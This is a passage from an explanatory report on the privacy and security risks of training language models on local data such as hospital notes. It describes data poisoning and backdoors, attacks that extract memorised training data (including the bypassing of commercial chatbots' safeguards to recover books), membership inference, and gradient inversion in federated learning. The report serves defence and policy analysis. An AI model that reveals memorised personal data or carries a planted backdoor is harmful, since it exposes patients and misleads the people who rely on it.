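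Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a persistent problem. Clean models learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake these for planted triggers. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model also remains an unsolved problem. If the poison came from a local project's own notes, the owner can delete the suspect notes and repeat the fine-tuning from the original model, which is easier than removing the backdoor. If the backdoor was in the original model, the owner can choose a different model.

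### Can people who know the data do better?

A small organisation can have people read all its training data, which no developer of a large model can do. At two minutes per note, one person could read 2,000 notes in less than two weeks and 20,000 in about four months. The readers would know the language, the local clinics and the usual treatments. Language models would do this less well because they have gaps in their local knowledge.

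*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) provides some evidence that people judge such material more consistently. Three researchers checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain for false facts, broken logic and misused or invented programming functions, and found at least one defect in 68% of them. They agreed with each other at 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the researchers at only 0.16 to 0.57. But the researchers knew that the documents came from a poisoning project and what kinds of error to look for, which a doctor checking routine notes would not know.

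Readers don't have to catch every bad note. If an attacker plants 90 and readers find half, the remaining 45 are fewer than it took to poison GPT-3.5. Finding one also gives the service a reason to check everything else by the same author. But an attacker could plant more, and Sun and colleagues needed only 10 examples to make models favour a particular word.

Human reviewers are unlikely to reliably detect an attack like Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test this, but the poisoned answers looked harmless to them. Against a dishonest clinician or labeller, knowing who wrote each example may be more useful than reading it closely.

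A simple count by drug and labeller would expose the labeller who leaves one drug's side effects out of every summary, even though any single omission could be a reasonable way to save space. If the other labellers mention the side effects in 80% of their summaries of notes that mention the drug, an honest colleague with 60 such notes would mention them about 48 times, while this one never does. If the same person had summarised every note that mentions the drug, there would be no other summaries to compare with, and the service would need someone else to redo a sample.

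## How much of its training data does a model reveal, and what limits it?

A finished model can leak training data even if nobody has poisoned it or stolen the stored files. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats a passage as memorised if the model gives it a higher probability than ordinary predictability would explain. Extraction also requires the model to produce the passage when prompted. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or a good guess at one, and checks whether the model predicts it unusually well.

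A membership test is only useful if it rarely flags the wrong people. Suppose a psychiatric clinic trains a model on 1,000 patients, and an attacker tests 100,000 people, including all 1,000. A test that catches half the patients and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 500 patients and 990 other people. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the 990 falls to 99, and most of the people flagged are patients.

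### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can produce a training passage without memorising it, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues therefore compared training passages with similar ones the model had never seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the text exactly.

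The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. It also did so for 1.84% of the passages it had not seen, so ordinary prediction could account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A long exact match is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

A hospital could run the same test by keeping some notes out of training. If it holds back N notes, and m of them score at least as high as the note under suspicion, the chance of a false alarm is

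p = (1 + m) / (N + 1)

With 99 notes held back from training, a training note that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/100. Testing 1,000 training notes at that level would produce about ten false alarms if the model had memorised none of them. A low score doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised a note, since a different prompt might make the model reproduce it.

Memorised text can also be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author for comparison. The model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts at each passage could reliably extract only 12.3% word for word. If a model produces a passage with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Some passages had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, which was still too high to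 be explained by guessing. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one such passage, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

### Books from commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting their training data, but these don't always work. For *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

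| Model | Share of the book recovered (%) | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking of the companies' safeguards. Most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The team told the companies about the method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. It still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

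The results show that a model can store a very long text almost perfectly. They are weaker evidence about whether a model would store a patient's notes, because a famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full and in quotations.

### Personal details in fine-tuning data

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested a case much closer to the invented health service. They fine-tuned models to draft follow-up plans, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital's orthopaedics department. Patients' and doctors' names appeared in the notes the models read, but not in the plans they learned to write.

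The team then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, and in a stronger test also gave the name's first letter. In that stronger test, the small Llama 3.2 1B completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, though both totals covered only 15 different names. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the count fell from 83 before fine-tuning to 48 after.

The count was far higher when any name from the dataset qualified as a match. Llama 3.2 1B produced 11,754 such matches after fine-tuning on the summaries, but it had already produced 9,638 before. Most of these matches are presumably common German names that any model might generate. Without the earlier figure, the hospital might have concluded that its model was revealing the names of thousands of patients.

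The leak appears much smaller under the strict test, but even a small leak may be enough for an attacker who cares about only one patient. Szep and colleagues also found that more elaborate prompts recovered more than their attack did, so their counts are closer to a minimum.

### Does repetition make leakage worse?

Most research finds that a model is more likely to reveal text that appears many times in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data. Each appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker knew the text that came before each one.

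Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing up to ten copies, then 7.7% at 20 and 61.7% at 50. To check that the differences weren't due to some details being easier to learn, the researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details at different frequencies. It revealed none of them at one copy, 36% at five and 90% at ten.

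Szep and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the number of times a name appeared in the Munich summaries was a poor predictor of how often the model produced it, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most common, yet the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate tenfold. Noor and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as confirming that frequency matters.

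The two results are compatible. Explaining 24% of the variance corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.49. Noor and colleagues also repeated the same passage each time and trained the model to output personal details, whereas a doctor's name in a real hospital appears in many different contexts and is irrelevant to the task. Copying a whole note 20 times is probably much riskier than mentioning a name in 20 different notes. The invented service could reduce its risk by keeping names and phone numbers out of the summaries its model learns to write.

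A model's membership signal is a poor guide to which details it will reveal. Noor and colleagues used a test that, on some models, distinguished training examples from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96. When they used its scores to predict which planted details an attacker could extract, the AUC was 0.544, barely better than guessing. An organisation worried about both membership inference and extraction therefore has to test for each separately.

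### Smaller languages and translated prompts

Training on text in a small language doesn't in itself seem to make a model much more or less likely to reveal its data. Szep and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages. It revealed names more often in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish, but typically by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

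*Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared memorisation of pretraining text in 95 languages. Many languages with little text had lower memorisation rates than the largest ones. Among similar languages, however, models tended to memorise more from those with less text. The correlation between the amount of text and memorisation was −0.24 for exact matches and −0.56 for a probability-based measure, on a scale from −1 to 1. A small language with large relatives might therefore be more exposed than an isolated one, though nobody has shown this for fine-tuning on local records.

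An attacker can extract training data using prompts in a different language from the data. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) took English web pages containing personal details and translated the text before each detail into French, Italian, Spanish and German. For multilingual models, the best translated prompts recovered 91.4% as many Twitter handles as the English originals, 69.2% as many email addresses and 28.6% as many phone numbers. Translated prompts worked much less well on models trained mainly on English.

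Those percentages are relative to the English prompts, which recovered only a small share of the details. Llama 3.2 3B produced 548 of 9,005 handles in English and 501 in Italian. Some may have been guesses, because a handle often resembles the person's name, and the comparison did not include passages the models had never seen. The attack also depended on close wording. Paraphrasing the English text reduced the handles and email addresses recovered to between a quarter and a third of the original number, and paraphrasing it in another language reduced them to about a tenth.

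All the languages in that experiment are large, so the result may not hold for Estonian or Danish. But a hospital that checks its model for leaks only in the local language could miss leaks in English.

### How poisoning can increase leakage

An attacker who can write to the training data may be able to make a model reveal more about other people's records. Training on a record that the model already predicts well hardly changes the weights, so a membership test can normally find little trace of it.

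An attacker who can add training data can make a model reveal more about whether a particular record was in it, an attack Tramèr and colleagues described in 2022. Suppose a model assigns diagnosis codes and, without training on a certain patient's note, would give the note's correct code a probability of 0.95. Adding the note to the training data changes the weights little, because the update is proportional to the error, which is only 1 − 0.95, or 0.05. If the attacker adds several copies of the note with the wrong code, the probability of the correct code drops to 0.05. The genuine note then produces an error of 0.95 and an update 19 times as large, so the model's answer depends much more on whether that note was in the training data.

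The attacker needs to be able to write to the training data and query the model, and a labeller with a login to the finished system could do both. Searching for near-identical notes with conflicting codes would catch the crudest version of the attack.

How much a model leaks can also depend on the pretrained model it started from. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a tampered pretrained model leaked more private data after its victim fine-tuned it. The paper's own experiments show that further fine-tuning can make details recoverable again after a model has stopped revealing them.

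### Removing duplicates and names

The simplest precaution is to remove repeated text before training. This should help, because leakage rose sharply with the number of copies in the experiments by Noor and colleagues. But near-copies also cause memorisation, according to research that Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) review in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. Clinicians often paste an earlier note into a new one and change a few lines, so a search for exact duplicates would miss much of the repeated text. A patient with 30 appointments also has 30 genuine notes, and deleting most of them would remove useful information.

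Hospitals commonly strip names and addresses from patient records. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 5,000 synthetic patient records and 100 invented patients, each taking a drug with a made-up name. The invented patients' records appeared between 1 and 64 times. A filter replaced names, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders but left the drug names alone. When the invented patients' records were repeated many times, models trained on the filtered records predicted the made-up drug names about as easily as models trained on the originals.

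The secret in this test was never a name, and a real note can also identify someone without one, through a rare disease, an unusual job or the date of an accident. A filter that looks for names will leave these details in.

Zhao and colleagues had a language model rewrite each record and replace any rare detail with a plausible fictional one. This protected the secrets much better than the filter did and reduced performance less than differential privacy did, but it doesn't guarantee protection. It can also make the records medically wrong. In one example, the rewriter replaced the made-up drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. Replacing rare details would also remove information that a model needs to help with rare conditions.

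As a rewriter, GPT-5.5 protected the secrets better than Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that a hospital could run on its own machines. But to use GPT-5.5, the hospital would have to send its raw records to another company.

Developers can also train a finished model to withhold names. Szep and colleagues found that this worked more reliably than differential privacy against an attacker who tried each prompt 32 times. But the developer needs a good list of the names to protect and might overlook other identifying details.

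### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, so nobody has to decide which details are sensitive. The usual method changes ordinary training in three ways.

1. **Clip each example's gradient.** The program calculates a separate gradient *g* for each example and multiplies it by min(1, C/‖*g*‖), where ‖*g*‖ is its length and C is a fixed limit. A gradient four times as long as the limit shrinks to a quarter of its length, and one within the limit stays the same.
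2. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients in the batch, then adds a random number to each component of the total. The typical size of these numbers is σ × C, where the developer chooses σ.
3. **Count the privacy spent.** Every update reveals a little about the examples in its batch. An accounting program adds up the cost of all the updates, and the developer sets the noise and the length of training so that the total stays within a chosen budget, ε (epsilon). More noise lowers the cost of each update, as does using a smaller random share of the data.

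A pattern shared by many examples survives the noise because their gradients add up, while a detail found in only one example is hard to distinguish from noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google pretrained entirely in this way. Its σ was 0.61, so the noise in each component was more than half the largest contribution any single example could make. But each batch contained about 518,000 examples, whose combined gradients could easily outweigh the noise.

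A local project can't use batches of that size. The invented service has only 20,000 notes, so it would have to accept either more noise relative to the signal or a larger ε.

Clipping the gradients and adding noise both seem necessary. When Noor and colleagues clipped without adding noise, Llama 3.2 1B revealed far fewer details at ten copies, but all of them at 50 copies. Gemma 3 1B, also at 50 copies, revealed 83.3% of the details with clipping and 61.7% without it.

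### What the guarantee promises

Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ by one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The value δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the main limit. To apply this to membership inference, let D contain a patient's record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models for which the attacker's test says "this patient was in the data". The left side is then the test's true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. This gives

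true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If the attacker accepts false positives 0.1% of the time and δ is negligible, the ceilings are as follows:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

A model with ε = 2 would let the attacker correctly identify about seven of the psychiatric clinic's 1,000 patients, but the attacker would also wrongly flag 99 people who were never patients. At ε = 8, the formula would allow the attacker to identify all 1,000.

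The limit applies to whatever the developer counts as one record. For a group of k records, the exponent becomes k × ε, and δ grows as well. A patient with ten notes in a dataset protected at ε = 2 per note has a weaker guarantee, ε = 20, unless the developer treats all of a patient's notes as one record.

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences separately, and a document could appear in the training data up to seven times. For a short document that appeared seven times, the bound on ε would rise to 14, which gives no useful limit. The guarantee also covers only the data used in private training. A hospital that privately fine-tunes an ordinary open-weight model protects its own notes, but the model may still reveal its original pretraining data.

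In experiments, private training has protected data much better than these limits guarantee. Sinha and colleagues tested about 1 million passages from VaultGemma's training data and found no memorisation, whereas every other Gemma model they compared had some. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with ε = 5 and extracted none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts, even when a detail appeared 50 times. They also extracted none at ε = 8 in a smaller set of tests.

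The difference arises because the guarantee covers every possible attacker, including one who knows all the other records, while an experiment tests only specific attacks. A hospital might reasonably use ε = 8 as a practical precaution, but it should not tell patients that the mathematical guarantee protects them.

### What it costs

Private pretraining made VaultGemma perform roughly like an ordinary model from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.24%, compared with 39.75% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.00% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On easy science questions, it scored 51.78%, compared with 71.34% for Gemma 3 1B and 51.10% for GPT-2. Gemma 3 has a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole difference between those two.

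Private fine-tuning can be expensive too. Noor and colleagues measured how accurately their models sorted news stories into four topics and judged whether one sentence followed from another:

| Model | News topics, ordinary (%) | News topics, ε = 5 (%) | Sentence pairs, ordinary (%) | Sentence pairs, ε = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 47.4 |
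| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 58.0 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7 | 47.8 | 54.1 | 32.4 |

The losses may be larger than necessary, because the team kept the comparison fair by using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for ordinary and private training. Szep and colleagues report that private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and more time. In their own experiments on the Munich summaries, private training cut the broader count of matching names by more than 60%, but the results varied a lot from run to run.

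Multiple-choice tests may also miss the most serious problem for a hospital, which is a model that writes false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles that included 124 about AI products it could not have seen before. They then asked it to write articles about those products and checked each claim against the originals. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With differentially private fine-tuning, 33.8% were correct at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% before any fine-tuning.

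At ε = 8, the model had learned the articles' style but not their facts, and it filled the gaps with false statements. Perplexity, which developers often use to judge private training, did not reveal this, since the private models often predicted the articles' text better than the ordinary model did. Human readers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. Privately trained VaultGemma made more factual errors than the ordinary Gemma models. A clinical model that writes fluent summaries containing invented facts could do more harm than an obviously poor one.

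### Why small groups lose more

Private training tends to reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019. In a batch of 1,000 patient notes, for example, 20 might come from a minority group. If each note's contribution is clipped to at most 1, the majority's notes can add at most 980 to any pattern they share, and the minority's at most 20. If the noise has a typical size of 10, the majority's pattern can be up to 98 times as strong as the noise, but the minority's only twice as strong.

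Clipping makes this worse. A model usually predicts an under-represented group poorly at first, so that group's examples have longer gradients, and clipping shortens those gradients more. In ordinary training, they would have helped the model catch up on that group.

Ramesh and colleagues found something similar for rare facts. A privately trained model learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times, and under stricter privacy budgets the model did not learn it even at the highest frequency they tried. They did not compare groups of people. But if a disease appears in only four notes from a minority, as it might in the invented service, a model trained at a low ε would probably learn almost nothing about the disease in that group.

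The noise added in private training makes it harder for a model to learn from a small number of records. This is a problem for local datasets, because organisations often collect them to teach a model about people and facts that larger datasets leave out. Treating all of a patient's notes as one record gives patients a more meaningful privacy guarantee, but it makes learning from a few patients even harder. An organisation that uses private training should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group it can identify, with and without the noise.

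### What it guarantees against poisoning

The same inequality limits poisoning, because a poisoned note is also a record. Let D′ be the clean dataset, D the same data plus one poisoned note, and S the set of models that behave as the attacker wants. If training on the clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing such a model, then at ε = 2, ignoring δ, one poisoned note can raise that chance to at most 0.74%.

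With two poisoned notes, the exponent is 4 and the ceiling rises to 5.5%. With three, the ceiling is 40%, and with four, the formula gives no ceiling. By comparison, the vote among 50 classifiers in the earlier example withstood 12 added notes.

A guarantee of ε = 2 per document offers practically no protection against the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, because the exponent would be 500. Private training might still weaken a backdoor in practice, since it stopped models from revealing details repeated 50 times, even though the exponent there was 250. But those leakage experiments did not test whether a backdoor would survive, and an attacker's examples can all push the model in the same direction. To get the protection of ε = 2 against 50 poisoned notes together, the invented service would need an ε of 0.04 per note, and the noise this requires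 would probably prevent the model from learning most of what it could from the genuine notes.

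## Does keeping data under local control make it safer?

Local control can mean at least five things, and an organisation can have one of them without the others.

| Form of control | What it helps prevent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in the country | Routine copying of records to servers abroad | A foreign court order to the storage company's owner |
| Local law | Uses that local courts can punish | Misuse by people whom those courts can't reach |
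| Locally held encryption keys | The storage company reading the files | Theft of the keys, or misuse by staff who hold them |
| Community consent | Uses that the community has not agreed to | Someone ignoring the agreement |
| Training on local machines | Sending raw records to another company | Leaks from the finished model |

None of these stops a clinician with a valid login from writing false notes.

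Who holds the encryption keys may matter more than where the data is stored, although storage gets the most political attention. Lboukili (2026), in *How to Create a Path to Real AI Sovereignty*, compares two hypothetical organisations. The first hosts its AI in its own country but depends on a closed model whose vendor can end the licence. The second rents a foreign cloud but holds its own keys, tests the model itself and can change vendors. Lboukili argues that the second has more control.

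### Te Hiku Media's speech recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, relies heavily on consent and contracts. It started in 1990 and is collectively owned by five iwi (tribes), according to a media release from RNZ, the country's public radio broadcaster. Its archive covers more than 30 years and includes about 1,000 hours of people speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on material contributed with full consent, and that contributors keep ownership.

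Te Hiku used old radio programmes and newly requested clips to build software that transcribes spoken Māori. Citing Time magazine, Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that the software is 92% accurate and outperforms similar attempts by large technology companies. The government-funded Papa Reo project, which began in 2020, aims to help smaller Indigenous communities build such tools and keep sovereignty over their data (The IBR, *Teaching the machines to speak*).

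Anyone who wants to connect their own software to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a binding agreement. Te Hiku's kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, and using the tools to build other collections of Māori language.

These terms fit the CARE principles for Indigenous data, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Te Hiku's tools benefit the community by supporting its language, and the licence gives the community authority over how they are used. Responsibility means that data users must show how they support Indigenous people, and ethics means putting those people's rights and wellbeing first throughout the data's life.

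The CARE principles protect groups as well as individuals. A company could breach them by using a speech model to sell Māori lessons without the community's agreement, even if the model revealed nothing about any one speaker. Privacy methods such as differential privacy don't address this kind of use.

Te Hiku's approach probably also makes some kinds of poisoning harder. A stranger can't add data to the collection by posting comments on websites or buying an expired web address, and a bad recording should be easier to trace when the contributor is known. A licence gives Te Hiku grounds to cut off access or sue if a customer copies the software's output, though it can't prevent the copying.

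### Foreign demands for data stored at home

The security case for residency rules is that they reduce the number of copies, transfers and foreign courts with jurisdiction over the data. The rules work best if the storage company has no foreign owner and does no business abroad.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. If a US company owns a subsidiary with a data centre in Oslo, American investigators can serve a warrant on the parent company in the United States. If the parent can tell the subsidiary's engineers to copy a customer's files, it probably has control of those files. The company can object that handing them over would break Norwegian law, but a US judge may still enforce the warrant. A court can also forbid the company from telling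 the customer about the warrant.

If the customer holds the only keys, the company can hand over only encrypted files. This works well for backups but is harder to arrange for training on the company's machines, which normally requires decrypting the data there.

Governments clearly have this legal power, but there is little public evidence of how often they use it against local datasets. The Canadian government found no documented case involving Canadian enterprises, though secrecy orders could have kept such cases from becoming public.

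### Can residency rules weaken security?

Residency rules can also get in the way of defenders. In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, Swire and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) argue that the rules make it harder for an international organisation to manage its security as a whole. They also argue that the rules cut organisations off from outside security services, a global market of roughly $300 billion a year, and hinder the sharing of information about attacks. For instance, a security company might recognise a stolen login only by comparing records from two countries, and those records often contain personal data.

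Their main evidence is a review of ISO 27002, an international list of security controls. A companion paper, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024), reports their conclusion that localisation would harm 13 of the list's 14 categories. This shows that the problem is broad, but not how many extra breaches localisation would cause. Swire is research director of the Cross-Border Data Forum and senior counsel at the law firm Alston & Bird, so he has professional ties to the debate over data transfers.

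Replacing a shared system with several local ones makes a breach somewhere more likely but limits how much each breach exposes. Suppose five countries of equal size share one system with a 2% chance of a breach each year. If each country builds its own equally secure system, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 10%, but each breach exposes only a fifth of the records. The expected loss is the same, and a single breach can't expose everything. If small local teams run their systems less well and the risk rises to 5% each, the expected loss is two and a half times as high. Whether local control is safer therefore depends largely on how well local teams can defend their systems, and neither side seems to have good measurements of that.

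Swire and Kennedy-Mayo are mainly concerned with "hard" localisation, which forbids sending personal data abroad. A hospital that chooses to keep its clinical notes in the country can still send security logs to a foreign specialist, so it gets much of the benefit of local storage without losing outside help. A law that covers every kind of personal data may forbid sending those logs.

### Releasing a model can export its data

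Data residency rules may do little to protect records once an organisation releases a model trained on them. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so anyone in another country can download it in minutes or hours, along with any passages it has memorised. The organisation can't recall those copies if a patient later withdraws consent or somebody invents a better way to extract memorised text.

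Keeping a model's weights in the country reduces the risk of leaking training data, but users abroad may still extract data by querying the model. A hospital therefore needs rules for the model as well as for the patient notes used to train it.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

In the EU, if a model itself contains personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the model too, including the regulation's restrictions on transfers abroad. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on this in December 2024 after a request from Ireland. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce it.

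The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. This must hold for every person in the training data. The EDPB describes the permitted likelihood as "insignificant" but gives no number. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

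The condition applies to every person, so a low average leakage rate isn't enough. The hospital would have trouble calling a model anonymous if it reliably reveals one patient, even if it protects the other 19,999 well.

Regulators may also demand stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only employees can use. They should look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and which attacks it tested. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. If the developer's documents don't show that its measures worked, regulators can find that the developer failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

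A later judgment may limit who has to treat a model as personal data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people. The case concerned written comments about a bank's collapse, not an AI model. By the same reasoning, a model might contain personal data for the hospital but not for a foreign company that can't identify any patients. That would be harder to argue for a model on the open web, because some people who download it may know the patients.

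### How federated learning works

In federated learning, which the EXAM hospitals used for their COVID-19 model, a typical round goes as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the current model to the participating hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which shows how its training changed the weights.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model.
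5. The coordinator sends out the new model, and the process repeats until the model is good enough.

In the simplest version, each hospital calculates one gradient from one batch of records and sends that. More often, it takes many training steps before sending anything. If a hospital has N records, uses batches of B and makes E passes through the data, the number of local steps is

U = E × N / B

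Training on 2,000 notes in batches of eight for three passes takes 750 steps. The number of steps matters because an update after one step can reveal much more than an update after hundreds.

### How an update can reveal a record

Suppose a small network receives a patient's age and heart rate, 70 and 90. In a first-layer unit, the gradient for each weight is that weight's input multiplied by an error signal. The unit also adds a constant, called a bias, to its total, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal itself. If the error signal is 0.2, the update contains 14, 18 and 0.2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the patient's exact age and heart rate.

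A larger batch mixes patients' gradients together. If the same unit also responds to a patient aged 40 with a heart rate of 60, and the error signal for this patient is 0.1, the gradients add up to 18, 24 and 0.3. Dividing the first two sums by the third gives an age of 60 and a heart rate of 80, which matches neither patient.

But many units respond only to some inputs. If another unit responds only to the 70-year-old, the attacker can recover that person's record from that unit, calculate its contribution to the mixed unit and subtract it. The remainder is 4, 6 and 0.1, which reveals the 40-year-old's record.

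*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) repeated this subtraction for whole batches. The coordinator followed the rules and only examined the updates, but it recovered 99.7% of the pictures in batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. For tables of smartphone movement data, which look more like hospital measurements, the figures were 100%, 47.5% and 11.5%. The coordinator tended to recover unusual examples first, so patients with rare conditions might be at greater risk.

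These results are strong, but the conditions were narrow. The network had only two layers, and each participant sent a single gradient. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi left updates that combine several local training steps to future work.

A dishonest coordinator can recover more data by altering the model before sending it out. In the same study, this raised recovery above 90% for batches of several hundred examples on many of the datasets. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that participants can detect such tampering by running statistical checks on the model's weights before they train it.

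### Images from realistic models

In deeper networks, attackers usually have to guess the training image. They start with random noise, calculate the update it would produce, and adjust the image until its update resembles the real one. This is harder when the hospital trains for several steps before sending its update, because the attacker sees only the sum of gradients from different versions of the model.

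In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how the number of local training steps affects the reconstruction of batches of eight small pictures. They scored how much each reconstruction differed from its original, and treated those scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The average score was 0.005 after one local step, 0.040 after two, 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight. A hospital taking 750 steps would be far outside the range where the attack worked.

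Reconstruction worked only early in training, and best for fewer than 30 pictures smaller than 64 by 64 pixels. Fine details often disappeared even when the general shape survived. In one case, the attack recovered the outline of a clock but not the time. Rounding the updates to fewer digits, which many systems already do to save bandwidth, helped defend against the attack.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker nearly every advantage. In its main tests on modern image models, each participant trained on one picture for one step, and the attacker knew the picture's label. Only one of five standard image classifiers, Swin-T, revealed a partly recognisable picture, and the attack on Swin-T failed when the batch contained two pictures. Three systems for locating objects in pictures also resisted attack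 when participants trained them in the normal way.

These findings may not apply to hospitals, because many medical imaging systems use small networks and low-resolution pictures. Valadi and colleagues found similar designs vulnerable. The researchers tested only one target picture in each setting and did not let the attacker use a separate model trained on similar images. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software.

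Attackers can also partly overcome the protection that local training steps provide. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked image models after participants had made one or two passes through their data, in batches of four and eight. Attacks that simulated each of the participant's training steps consistently produced better reconstructions of the data than attacks that treated the update as a single step.

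### Text is easier to recover

Language models may be more exposed. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, and in many models only the lists for tokens in the training text receive a gradient from the input. An attacker who sees the update can then tell which words the participant used, but still has to work out their order.

Attacks that recover training text from model updates have improved quickly. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) compares methods whose largest tested batches grew from one text in 2019 to 128 in recent work. Training only a small adapter takes less computation and reveals fewer numbers, but it does not reliably prevent these attacks. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered text almost perfectly from adapter updates in a simulated federation of 100 users, although the language models were older and fairly small.

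In those attacks, the coordinator sees each participant's update separately. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary participant can recover other participants' text from the averaged update alone. The participant compares the shared model before and after a round and subtracts its own contribution. It then builds likely sentences from the tokens in the update, checks which ones would have produced matching gradients, subtracts those gradients and repeats the search.

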